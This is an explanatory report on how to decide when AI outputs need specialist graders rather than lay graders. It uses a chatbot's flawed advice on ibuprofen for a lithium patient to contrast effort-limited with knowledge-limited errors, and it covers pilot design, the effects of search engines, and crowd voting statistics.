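# Effort-limited and knowledge-limited errors: deciding which AI outputs need specialist graders

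## Two kinds of error and who can see them

Developers of AI systems, and the hospitals, firms and agencies that use them, need to know how often the systems' outputs are wrong. They usually find out by having people grade a sample of outputs and mark the errors. The graders may be people without training in the subject, or they may be specialists such as doctors, lawyers or engineers, who are scarcer and cost more. Which graders a job needs depends largely on the kinds of error in the outputs. A patient reader who doesn't know the subject can find some errors but will miss others, however long they look. The choice also depends on verifiability, which is how cheaply, quickly and conclusively someone can establish that an output is correct, and on stakes, which are the losses that follow if an error goes unnoticed.

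### One answer with five errors

Suppose a patient takes lithium, a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder. She tells a chatbot that she has a sore back, mentions that she has lately developed a tremor and diarrhoea, and asks what she can take for the pain. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, and its answer contains five errors:

- (a) It gives the dose as 400 mg three times a day and the daily total as 1,000 mg.
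- (b) It tells her in one place to take the tablets with food and in another to take them on an empty stomach.
- (c) It cites a journal article that does not exist.
- (d) It recommends ibuprofen without a word about the fact that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood.
- (e) It treats the tremor and the diarrhoea as harmless, although they may be signs of lithium toxicity.

Three times 400 is 1,200, so anyone who does the sum will catch the wrong total. (The dose itself is fine. In *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) advises taking one 400 mg tablet up to three times a day, and no more than three in 24 hours.) The two instructions about food contradict each other, so a reader can tell without a source that one must be wrong, and the same NHS advice, "ideally with or after food", shows which. Checking the invented article takes a few minutes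 with a search engine. Finding these errors requires time and the willingness to spend it, not knowledge of pharmacology, and a grader hurrying through a long queue of answers may well miss all three. Errors like these are effort-limited, meaning that a careful grader without special training will find them if given enough time.

The missing warning about lithium, by contrast, is a knowledge-limited error, one that a grader without the relevant specialist knowledge won't find by spending more time. A reader who has never heard that ibuprofen interacts with lithium will see nothing wrong with the sentence recommending it, even on the tenth reading. A pharmacist would probably notice the omission at once.

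But the pharmacist could also prove the error to the lay grader in a minute. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* names ibuprofen among the painkillers that can change lithium levels. For professionals, the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, has a *Summary of Product Characteristics* for Priadel, a brand of lithium tablet, dated September 2024. It lists ibuprofen's whole class, the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), among the drugs that may increase serum lithium, with an instruction to monitor levels more often when a patient starts or stops one. TEWV (2021), an NHS trust in the north of England, went further in a notice to its staff and called the interaction high-risk and potentially fatal. A demonstrable error is a knowledge-limited error that a lay grader can confirm once somebody points it out with a source.

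The MHRA does not list NSAIDs as a contraindication, and TEWV allows for cases where a patient must have both drugs, with extra blood tests until four weeks after the NSAID is stopped. The answer's error is therefore that it doesn't mention the risk, and a grader who marked it down for naming a forbidden drug would be mistaken.

Psychologists who study groups have long worked with this property, which they call demonstrability. Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, focuses on tasks with demonstrably correct solutions. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, reports research on organisational teams in which demonstrability appeared to be what lets one person persuade a group of the right answer. In the same way, one grader who knows about lithium and ibuprofen can persuade a group of graders who don't.

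She could not do the same with the reassurance about the symptoms, because someone could quote the same page to defend the chatbot or to condemn it. The NHS's *Side effects of lithium* lists diarrhoea and slight shaking of the hands as common side effects, usually mild. Further down, it lists diarrhoea (together with stomach ache and nausea) and shaking as signs of toxicity, for which the patient should call an ambulance. According to the MHRA document, fine hand tremor may persist in routine treatment, but fine resting tremor and diarrhoea are also signs of mild intoxication. GPnotebook's *Adverse effects*, a reference for doctors, describes such side effects as not usually dangerous but possibly the start of the toxic syndrome. Even a blood test may not settle the question, since toxicity can occur at normal lithium levels, according to Patient.info.

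The judgement depends on the whole case. The tremor is new and came with diarrhoea, which depletes salt and water, and a shortage of sodium raises the lithium concentration further. The ibuprofen would then raise it too, so the missing warning and the false reassurance make each other worse. A grader also can't play safe by always demanding the most alarming answer. The NHS's *Common questions about lithium* advises never stopping the drug suddenly, because the illness is likely to return, but stopping it straight away if toxicity is suspected.

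A lay grader with the NHS page in hand can confirm that "harmless" is too strong. But she cannot tell, even with more reading, whether the right answer was "ring your doctor today" or "go to hospital now". This is a knowledge-limited error that still needs a specialist's judgment after someone has pointed it out. In this report, a specialist is a grader with training and practice in the subject of the output.

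"Effort-limited" and "knowledge-limited" are working labels. The research literature speaks instead of effort-responsive tasks, and of cognitive labour as against cognitive capital.

### Why a missing sentence is hard to see

Apart from the pharmacology, the absent lithium warning is hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to check. A reader may find a false statement odd, remember something that conflicts with it, or look it up. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots, makes this argument about an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction. The patient gets no signal that anything is missing, so she has no reason to look for it elsewhere. To notice the omission, she would have to know already what a good answer would contain, and a lay reader doesn't.

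Omissions of this kind are easy to find in the output of recent models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message to test whether the model would notice. Given only a request for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression, GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed plan without acknowledging that it might lack important clinical information. The plan reads as complete and helpful.

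Two competent readers may both find an answer incomplete, but for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* describes a case where a clinician and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) both rated an answer incomplete, which a tally of verdicts would count as agreement. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the LLM judge flagged the lack of advice on when to seek help and of any mention of conditions such as preeclampsia.

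The evidence on how much harder omissions are to catch is less clear than the argument suggests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the published figures on human readers. In one study it cites, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted objective errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In a third, twelve radiologists found 61.8% on average, but the missing items were single words whose absence the surrounding text gave away. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but the results fit the idea that readers find a gap more easily when they have something to compare the text with. Every reader in these studies was a clinician, so the claim that omissions are especially hard for lay graders still rests on the argument rather than on measurement.

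### What more effort buys

*On data-limited and resource limited processes*, published by Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow in 1975, is a standard statement in cognitive psychology of the idea that effort helps up to a point, beyond which something else sets the limit. They call a process resource-limited while more resources, such as processing effort or memory capacity, would improve its result. It becomes data-limited once more resources would not help, because performance is then limited by the quality of the information the process has to work on.

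Norman and Bobrow plotted performance against resources. *Course Handout* (Smith, 2003) reproduces and explains the curve. Performance stays at zero until effort reaches a minimum, then jumps to a base level and climbs steadily. It may level off until effort reaches a second minimum, then climb again, fast at first and more slowly later. Eventually, extra effort changes nothing. Norman and Bobrow thought that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions", so the two terms describe parts of one curve more than they describe two classes of task.

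For grading, the curve plots the share of errors found against minutes spent per answer. A lay grader's curve for the wrong daily total rises within a minute or so and ends near the top. Her curve for the missing lithium warning stays near zero, because the "data" she lacks are facts about lithium, which she can't get by rereading the answer. A specialist's curve for the same error rises almost at once. A curve can also stay flat for a while before it rises. The lay grader can reread the invented citation for five minutes and learn nothing, since it looks like any other citation. Her curve rises only when she makes the effort to look it up with a search engine. Someone who measured her at two minutes and again at four might wrongly conclude that time does not help.

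Later writers moved the idea into economics. *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* discusses Norman and Bobrow, among others, and compares a person doing tasks to a manufacturer making products. The version most useful for grading came from the economist Colin Camerer and the psychologist Robin Hogarth, whose *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999) reviewed 74 studies in which experimenters varied how much they paid people for doing well. Economists tended to assume that higher pay makes people think harder and so do better. Camerer and Hogarth accepted that effort is a kind of labour, which pay can buy, but added cognitive capital, the skills, rules and tricks a person brings along, and production, their word for what the task requires. Effort improves the result only where the person's capital suits the task.

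Across the 74 studies, higher pay most often made no difference to average performance. When it did help, the tasks tended to need attention more than skill. Camerer and Hogarth cite an earlier, more thorough review by Bonner, Young and Hastie (1996), which found frequent gains in clerical work and in detection tasks such as spotting typos, but essentially none in problem-solving. Of the tasks in this literature, spotting typos is about the closest to catching an effort-limited error.

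One experiment in the review shows how much the benefit of extra effort can vary even when the material stays the same. Libby and Lipe (1992) had people study 28 internal controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Some received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each correct item, with a $5 bonus for each of the top five performers, and worked about three minutes longer. When asked to recall the controls from memory, the second group averaged 12.0 and the flat-fee group 9.8, a difference of about 22%. When asked to pick out the controls from a list that also contained false ones, they averaged 16.3 and 15.8, a difference of about 3%. The subject matter alone is therefore not enough to predict how much extra effort will help. Both tasks tested memory, not the ability to find errors, so the study does not show that knowledge limits graders.

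The review includes tasks in which financial incentives did not improve performance, for two opposite reasons. In a 1968 digit task, subjects' pupils widened when more money was at stake, a sign that they were trying harder, but their accuracy did not improve because they already got 88% right. In a notoriously difficult bidding problem, real money did not improve the bids because hardly anyone could work out the best one. Similarly, a grader whose results do not improve with time may be finding nearly all the errors or almost none, and you can tell which only from the share of errors they find.

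More effort can also make judgments worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people students' grades and a formula that predicted honours correctly 70% of the time. Unpaid subjects mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while paid subjects tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63%. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that findings of harm are likely to be controversial. Still, a lay grader under pressure to find errors might start marking unfamiliar but correct statements as wrong.

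Effort and knowledge, which Camerer and Hogarth call labour and capital, can partly substitute for each other. In their example, one person finds the cheapest route through a network by listing every route and comparing the costs, while another finds it by knowing to work backwards from the destination. Similarly, a lay grader who knew nothing about lithium would find the lithium warning if instructed to look up every drug in the answer against every drug the patient takes. There is no obvious routine like this for the judgment about the symptoms.

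"Enough time" has to mean the time that a grading job could offer. With unlimited time, a lay grader could take a degree in pharmacy, and then no error would be knowledge-limited. Camerer and Hogarth suppose that useful capital builds up over days of reflection or years of education, and hardly at all in an experiment of one to three hours. After *t* minutes, a grader with knowledge *k* finds some share *s*(*t*, *k*) of the errors of a given kind. Those errors are effort-limited if *s* reaches a high level within a feasible *t* when *k* is only general education. They are knowledge-limited if *s* stays low over the same range of *t* and rises only with *k*.

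The relevant *k* is narrow. In one auction experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, bidders in groups of three gradually learned to avoid overpaying. When the experimenters raised the number of bidders to six, the subjects should have bid lower, but they bid higher. What they had learned in three-bidder auctions did not carry over. Similarly, a surgeon may not have the specialist knowledge needed to grade the lithium answer.

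### Where no grader is wrong

Some disagreements between graders have nothing to do with error. Given a corrected version of the lithium answer, one grader might find it too long while another likes the detail. One might think that a chatbot should never name a painkiller to someone on lithium and should send her to a pharmacist. The other might accept ibuprofen for patients with no warning signs, if the answer explains the risk and the extra blood tests. They may agree on every fact about both drugs, and neither more time nor more training in pharmacology will resolve their disagreement.

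The University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving*, an outline of the psychology of groups, separates tasks that have a correct answer from tasks that have only a preferred one. It divides correct answers into those that are objectively correct and those that experts define. The sum of three doses is objectively correct or incorrect. The verdict on the tremor and diarrhoea comes closer to the expert-defined kind, where error is harder to distinguish from preference because, if experts disagree, it is not obvious that either side has made a mistake.

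A practical way to resolve the disagreement is to have the graders exchange reasons. If one of them hadn't considered that diarrhoea itself raises lithium levels, and changes her mind on hearing it, the disagreement was about knowledge. If they share all the facts and still differ over how cautious a chatbot ought to be, they hold different standards. Somebody with the authority to choose the standard must then do so and write it down before the grading starts, because a vote among graders would only show which standard most of them prefer.

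The distinction also helps us avoid reading every change in behaviour in an experiment as an improvement. Camerer and Hogarth set aside a group of studies in which money changed what people did but no one could say what the right behaviour was. For instance, people dividing a sum between themselves and a stranger usually kept more when the money was real, but that didn't make them better at dividing it. Likewise, ratings of tone or helpfulness may shift when graders get more time or pay, even if the graders haven't found any errors.

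### Crowds, panels and tiers

There are three broad ways to staff the grading. A crowd is several graders without specialist training in the subject, whose judgments are combined, for example by majority vote. A panel is a small group of specialists who all grade the same outputs. In a tiered design, cheaper graders or software check most outputs, and specialists check a selected subset.

We can measure how well a grader or design performs by its sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity, the share of error-free items it leaves unflagged. Each means little alone, because a grader who flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Computing either requires a reference set, which is a collection of outputs whose errors someone has already carefully identified.

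A single sensitivity figure can mislead when a reference set mixes the two kinds of error. Suppose a set contains 100 errors, 90 of them effort-limited and 10 knowledge-limited. A diligent crowd finds 81 of the 90 and none of the 10, for a sensitivity of 81%. A panel of busy pharmacists skims the arithmetic and finds 60 of the 90 and 9 of the 10, for a sensitivity of 69%. The crowd scores higher even though it missed every dangerous drug interaction in the set. Separate figures for the two kinds of error (90% and 0% for the crowd, 67% and 90% for the panel) show which errors each group can be trusted to find.

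A tiered design can miss the same errors. If specialists see only the answers that lay graders found suspicious, the lay graders will pass an answer whose only fault is the missing lithium warning, and no pharmacist will read it.

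## Testing which kind of error a task produces

Both kinds of error can turn up in a single answer, as in the lithium example, and the mix may change whenever a developer updates the model. To find out which kinds a task produces, a team can run a pilot in which lay graders mark answers whose errors the team already knows, with different amounts of time and help. The pilot has five steps:

1. Build a reference set out of real errors, planted errors and some answers without errors.
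2. Have lay graders mark the answers under several time limits, with nothing to consult.
3. Plot sensitivity against time, with a separate curve for each kind of error.
4. Repeat the longest time limit with a search engine allowed.
5. Point out each error that a grader missed, give her a source, and record whether she can confirm it.

A few specialists should mark the same answers so that the team can tell errors that take specialist knowledge to find from errors that nobody could find.

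### Where more time helped and where it didn't

The idea of plotting quality against time comes from research on pay. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) studied when bonuses improve work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for small payments. Following a suggestion by Camerer and Hogarth, they expected bonuses to help only on effort-responsive tasks, where trying harder produces better work. They tested four tasks, each with a base payment of 50 cents.

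In one task, workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words into which the researchers had inserted 20 typos. Some could earn an extra dollar by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found, and they caught 1.3 more on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the dollar unconditionally also caught 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with $0.97 for those who had to earn it. In a follow-up, a bonus of 5 cents made little difference. A bonus for accuracy also improved results in another task, where workers said which of 20 pairs of pictures were identical.

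Bonuses did not clearly help with the other two tasks. For handwriting recognition, 220 workers typed out two handwritten passages. For audio, 400 workers transcribed ten short clips of people with heavy accents, and none of three bonus schemes made a significant difference.

Ho and colleagues then looked at whether people who worked longer did better. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found, and each extra minute of comparing pictures with 0.17 more correct answers. They found no significant link between time and accuracy in the handwriting or audio tasks.

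The two flat results probably have different causes. Workers without a bonus already read 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. In the audio task they got only 75.4% right. One of the bonus groups did better than the control group on 52 of the 97 words and worse on 44, which looks like noise. Ho and colleagues suggest that the workers' ability limited their accuracy. But a recording too muffled for anyone to make out would produce the same result, and only a test on listeners who know the accents could rule that out.

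They advise anyone with a new task to pilot it with a small number of workers at fixed pay and plot time against quality. They also warn that their time results are not causal. They assigned bonuses at random, but the workers chose how long to spend, and conscientious people may both take longer and find more. The same doubt applies to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, in which returning workers spent more time and also judged better. If the weakest graders are the slowest, the bias runs the other way, and a plot may hide a real benefit of time.

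### Collecting errors for the reference set

A team can collect real errors from complaints, corrections and specialists' reviews of past outputs. These errors are realistic, but they include only those that somebody has already noticed. To cover the rest, the team can plant as many errors of each kind as it needs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted published newspaper corrections into categories, wrote synthetic errors to match, and tested language models on both the real and the synthetic errors. The corrections included wrong units and wrong Japanese characters of the kind that typing software inserts. Existing tests of AI errors do not focus on these categories, and someone inventing errors without real examples might well have left them out.

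Artificial test items can distort results even when average accuracy barely changes. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compared how well lay people judged the urgency of medical cases in traditional test descriptions and in descriptions designed to represent real use. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.9% on the traditional set and 62.4% on the representative one. But people recognised 67.5% of emergencies in the traditional set and 78.6% in the representative one, and their accuracy on cases that needed only self-care was 46.7% and 34.6% respectively. A team should therefore compare its planted errors with real ones separately for each kind of error.

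Each answer should contain only one error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowd workers some responses that a chatbot had written to a different request. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the facts did not depend on the request. Their judgment of relevance had apparently affected their judgment of accuracy. Similarly, a grader who catches the wrong daily total in the lithium answer may start to distrust the rest of it. The team should make five copies of the answer, each with one error, and have a second specialist check the remaining text, since reference answers can also be flawed.

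A grader can be right by accident, so she should get credit only if she marks the right passage and says what is wrong with it. If the error is an omission, she has to name what is missing. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,001 pairs of science questions and answers from an online forum, with experts' annotations showing exactly where the errors are. When nine language models tried to locate the errors, 61% of their wrong guesses pointed to text unrelated to the actual error. A team that grades science answers might borrow items from *ReFACT*.

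### Setting time limits and reading the curves

If the team randomly assigns graders to time limits of, say, 2, 5 and 15 minutes per answer, differences between the groups reflect the time allowed rather than the kind of person who takes longer. Such limits can affect how people judge news headlines. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent headlines to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks. Some headlines were genuine, and others had false information that GPT-4 had inserted. In about half the trials, chosen at random, readers had only seven seconds to read the headline but unlimited time to judge it. The limit raised accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and did not significantly change ratings of true ones.

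In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, time pressure reduced overall accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. People became worse at telling true from false but no more inclined to call everything true. To distinguish these effects, the pilot needs to include error-free answers and plot false alarms beside sensitivity. If both curves rise together, the graders may just be marking more of everything. Both experiments used headlines, so their results can't be used to estimate how many minutes a page of medical advice needs.

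The team should also record how long each grader actually took. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, people were less accurate when they had one second to compare two faces than when they had two or four seconds. But 6 of the 20 people did not keep to the one-second target over the whole experiment.

Pay also affects effort, so it has to be the same for everyone. In a proofreading study by Ho and colleagues, workers without a bonus who were guaranteed payment for finding a single typo found 1.5 fewer typos on average than workers without that guarantee. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) points out that workers can earn more by spending less time on each task and completing more tasks. Paying pilot graders by the minute is therefore safer than paying them by the answer.

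A curve that rises and then levels off indicates an effort-limited error, and the point where it levels off is roughly how much time is worth paying for. A curve that starts high and stays there means lay graders find the error quickly, as with the handwriting. A curve that stays low is harder to interpret. If specialists find the error, lay graders lack something that rereading does not supply, which could be knowledge or a tool such as a search engine. If specialists also miss it, the low curve is not evidence of a problem specific to lay graders.

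### Adding a search engine

A search engine does not necessarily turn missing knowledge into a matter of effort. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence of this, from five experiments. In one, Americans judged new articles that six professional fact-checkers were judging at the same time. People encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points *more* likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In another, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". The effect was about the same three to six months after publication, when more fact-checks might have been available.

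For the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues collected people's search results through a browser extension. Searching increased belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The increase was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable news sites, and the researchers found no increase among those who saw only very reliable sites. This pattern is suggestive, because the quality of the results was not assigned at random. The wording of the search also seemed to matter. When people searched for the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable source, against 21% for other queries. A lay grader who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine may run into the same problem.

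In the last experiment, searching also made people 15 points more likely to believe true articles. In grading terms, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. A pilot that counted only correct verdicts might have shown an improvement if it included enough true articles.

Drug information is a more favourable case for searching, because the results for lithium and ibuprofen aren't filled with false stories that publishers copy from each other. There is also evidence that searching can help people judge misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online, and the content score fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

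Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, tested lay people on medical questions more directly. They gave each of 5,000 American adults a short description of a patient and asked for up to three diagnoses and a judgment of how urgently the patient needed care, both before and after searching the internet. After an average of 12 minutes of searching, the share who named the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, while the share who judged the urgency correctly went from 74.5% to 74.1%. Physicians who worked without the internet got 95.7% of the diagnoses and 91.2% of the urgency judgments right. No group reconsidered its answers without searching, so the small gain in diagnosis may partly reflect second thoughts.

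The urgency result is relevant to error (e) in the lithium answer, the false reassurance about the tremor and diarrhoea. But the main analysis grouped emergencies with cases that needed a doctor the same day, because Levine and Mehrotra found that the physicians were somewhat inconsistent in separating the two. A grader of error (e) has to make that distinction, and lay people would probably score below 74% on it.

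Graders can still misjudge a claim when they are given the evidence. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowd workers who received evidence in its standard form still rated "mostly false" statements as truer than they were 62.2% of the time. So I would not treat an error as effort-limited merely because the correction is online. The team has to measure what graders do with a search engine, save their queries, and perhaps add a condition that limits them to a short list of trusted sites.

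### Pointing the error out

In the last step, the team shows each grader the errors she missed, with a source for each, and asks whether she agrees. If she can confirm an error, it is demonstrable, so a specialist has to find it but doesn't have to settle every argument about it.

A grader's agreement with a correction is weak evidence on its own, because she may trust whoever corrects her. In *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, the share of young people in China who disbelieved a false story rose from 43.1% to 65.4% after they saw a fact-check, while 17.7% went on believing it. The figures don't measure how many of those who changed their minds had checked the reasoning.

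The team can find out whether graders use the source or defer to the correction by mixing in false corrections. For example, if a version of the lithium answer recommends ibuprofen with the proper warnings, the team could mark this as an error on the grounds that the MHRA forbids the combination, and link to the MHRA document, which doesn't forbid it. A grader who is using the source will reject the false corrections and confirm the real ones. If she accepts both, she is deferring, and her confirmation is little evidence that a correction is right.

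For error (e), the grader should also say how urgently the answer ought to have told the patient to seek help.

### Confident wording

Lay graders miss some errors because of how the answer is written. Hosking and colleagues had language models write responses in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative one. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully annotated a subset for comparison. The table gives the share of responses in which each group reported a factual error.

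| Style of response | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted more errors in the authoritative responses than in the cautious ones, but the crowd reported fewer. Even if every crowd report was correct, the crowd caught at most about 9% of the factual errors in the authoritative responses, compared with at most 57% in the cautious ones. These figures are rough, because the researchers annotated 300 responses, about 60 in each of five styles, and acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased.

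The crowd workers may have missed errors because they spent too little time checking, rather than because they lacked knowledge. The instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes judging two responses against a list of criteria. They also missed errors that took no outside knowledge to detect. Among responses generated without an instruction about style, they reported that 5.0% misrepresented the request, while the researchers found 15.2%. A longer time limit might have revealed many of these errors, but Hosking and colleagues did not test one.

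Two newer papers offer similar but less precise evidence. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators, based on a small, specialised group at one institution. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which examined labels telling readers who wrote a comment, people rated sound comments 0.42 points above fallacious ones when the label was "Human" and 1.29 points above when it was "AI+Human".

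A pilot should therefore tell all graders the same thing about where the answers came from, and spread confident and cautious wording evenly across the kinds of error. If all the missing warnings are in confident answers and all the wrong sums are in hesitant ones, the curves will mix the effect of wording with the effect of graders' knowledge.

### Invented results for the lithium errors

Suppose a team takes the five kinds of error from the lithium example and plants 40 of each in answers about different medicines, with one error per answer. It also includes 40 answers without errors. One grader marks each answer in each condition, and nobody sees the same answer twice. This takes 148 hours of lay graders' time and 60 hours of specialists' time. The table below uses invented results to show how many of the 40 errors of each kind graders found, with a 95% confidence interval for the share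 found. The last row shows how many of the error-free answers they wrongly flagged.

| Planted error | Lay, 2 min | Lay, 5 min | Lay, 15 min | Lay, 15 min with search | Specialist, 15 min with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrong daily total | 22 (40–69%) | 34 (71–93%) | 38 (83–99%) | 38 (83–99%) | 34 (71–93%) |
| (b) Contradictory instructions | 14 (22–50%) | 30 (60–86%) | 37 (80–97%) | 36 (77–96%) | 35 (74–95%) |
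| (c) Invented citation | 1 (0–13%) | 2 (1–17%) | 2 (1–17%) | 36 (77–96%) | 37 (80–97%) |
| (d) Missing interaction warning | 0 (0–9%) | 1 (0–13%) | 2 (1–17%) | 10 (14–40%) | 36 (77–96%) |
| (e) False reassurance | 3 (3–20%) | 4 (4–23%) | 4 (4–23%) | 6 (7–29%) | 30 (60–86%) |
| No error | 3 (3–20%) | 4 (4–23%) | 6 (7–29%) | 5 (5–26%) | 2 (1–17%) |

The wrong totals and contradictions are effort-limited, and a team that stopped at two minutes would have badly underestimated the lay graders' ability to find them. The invented citations are effort-limited too, although they look knowledge-limited when the graders don't have a search engine.

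Search also seems to help lay graders find the missing warnings. They find 20 percentage points more with it (confidence interval about 4 to 36), but still far fewer than specialists do. When the team points out the 30 warnings they missed with search, the lay graders confirm 28 (confidence interval 79–98%), and they accept only 3 of 30 false corrections (3–26%). The missing warnings are therefore knowledge-limited but demonstrable.

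Lay graders confirm 24 of the 34 false reassurances they missed (54–83%), but they also accept 21 of 34 false corrections (45–76%). They can't reliably tell a good correction from a bad one, so these errors still need a specialist's judgment.

All of these intervals treat the judgments as independent. If one specialist marks many of the answers, or a few lay graders mark most of them, the true uncertainty is larger.

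### Too few planted errors

With five planted errors of each kind instead of 40, the same pilot could easily have misled the team. Suppose lay graders with a search engine really find 30% of missing warnings. They would find none of the five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the team would conclude that searching is useless. They would find three or more about 16% of the time, and the team would conclude that lay graders catch most missing warnings.

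Curves are even less reliable, because they depend on differences between estimates. If true sensitivity rises from 40% at five minutes to 60% at fifteen, a pilot with five errors at each time limit will show a flat or falling curve 37% of the time, compared with about 4% for a pilot with 40 errors at each limit. Ho and colleagues' advice to use a small number of workers therefore calls for caution, since a flat curve in a small pilot may be just noise.

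Adding graders does not make up for testing too few errors. If 400 people mark the original lithium answer, the team will know quite precisely how many notice that one missing warning. It will know almost nothing about whether they would notice missing warnings about other drug interactions, some of which lay people may have heard of. A large number of graders also does not guarantee a conclusive result. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) reports low statistical power for an experiment with 96 crowd workers.

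When sensitivity is near 50%, a team can estimate it to within about 15 percentage points by testing 40 errors of a kind. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 96 errors. A team that can't test that many of every kind should prioritize the errors that would do the most harm if lay graders missed them.

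## What adding more graders can and cannot fix

A pilot measures how often one grader finds each kind of error. If that rate is too low, hiring more graders of the same sort and pooling what they find works very well for some errors and hardly at all for others.

### The chance that somebody finds the error

Suppose that a share *k* of the people a team could recruit know enough to see a particular error, that each of them finds it with probability *q* when marking the answer, and that the others never find it. A grader picked at random then finds the error with probability *kq*. If *n* such graders work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *kq*)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *kq*)ⁿ.

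Anyone can see the contradictory instructions about food in the lithium answer, so *k* is 1. If hurried graders each catch the contradiction only 40% of the time, at least one of five will catch it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

For the missing warning, suppose that 2% of crowd graders know that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, and that 90% of those graders would notice the omission. The chance that at least one of five graders notices it is then 9%, and it takes 127 graders to raise that chance to 90%. A single pharmacist who notices it 90% of the time does equally well, so the crowd is cheaper only if the pharmacist costs more than 127 times as much per answer as one crowd grader.

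The team could instead use a short quiz to find the 2% who know about the lithium interaction, and have them grade every answer that mentions lithium. But someone may know about the interaction only because she takes lithium herself, in which case she will be no help with answers about blood thinners.

Extra graders can also substitute for extra time. In the invented pilot results, lay graders found 14 of the 40 contradictions in two minutes and 37 in fifteen. Five graders working two minutes each, or ten minutes in total, would together find about 88%. They would also wrongly flag about 32% of the error-free answers, compared with 15% for one grader who took fifteen minutes.

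### Majority votes and single flags

All of these figures are for a team that acts on any flag, even if only one grader raises it. Many grading jobs take a majority vote instead. If each of five graders finds an error 40% of the time, three or more of them find it only 32% of the time, which is worse than one grader working alone. Adding graders lowers the rate further, to 25% for a majority of 11 and 15% for a majority of 25.

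The usual argument for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. Miller (1994) explains in *Individual Errors and Collective Performance* that the theorem implies a group's majority verdict will be better than its average member's if certain conditions hold. In the simplest version, one condition is that each voter is right more than half the time. That is plausible when people choose between two answers to a question they have all considered. But a grader who doesn't flag a passage may never have thought about it, and a majority rule counts her silence as a vote that the passage is correct.

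The table compares three rules for five graders. It assumes that each grader wrongly flags 5% of error-free answers.

| Rule | Finds an error that each grader sees 40% of the time | Finds an error that each grader sees 1.8% of the time | Flags an error-free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 92% | 9% | 23% |
| At least two flags | 66% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Majority (three or more) | 32% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

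Accepting any single grader's flag finds the most errors but also raises the most false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error that each grader sees 40% of the time, five graders will together flag about 92 of those answers and about 204 of the 900 error-free ones. With 127 graders, nearly every error-free answer gets at least one flag, and the average is more than six. Flags from the two or so graders who noticed the missing lithium warning would be hard to distinguish from the false alarms.

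The team therefore needs a second step, in which somebody checks each flag before anyone acts on it. In the example, the checker has 296 answers to look at instead of 1,000, and knows which passage to look at in each. (The confirmed flags don't give the error rate, because some errors got no flag. To estimate it, specialists also have to grade a sample of the unflagged answers.)

### How one correct grader persuades the others

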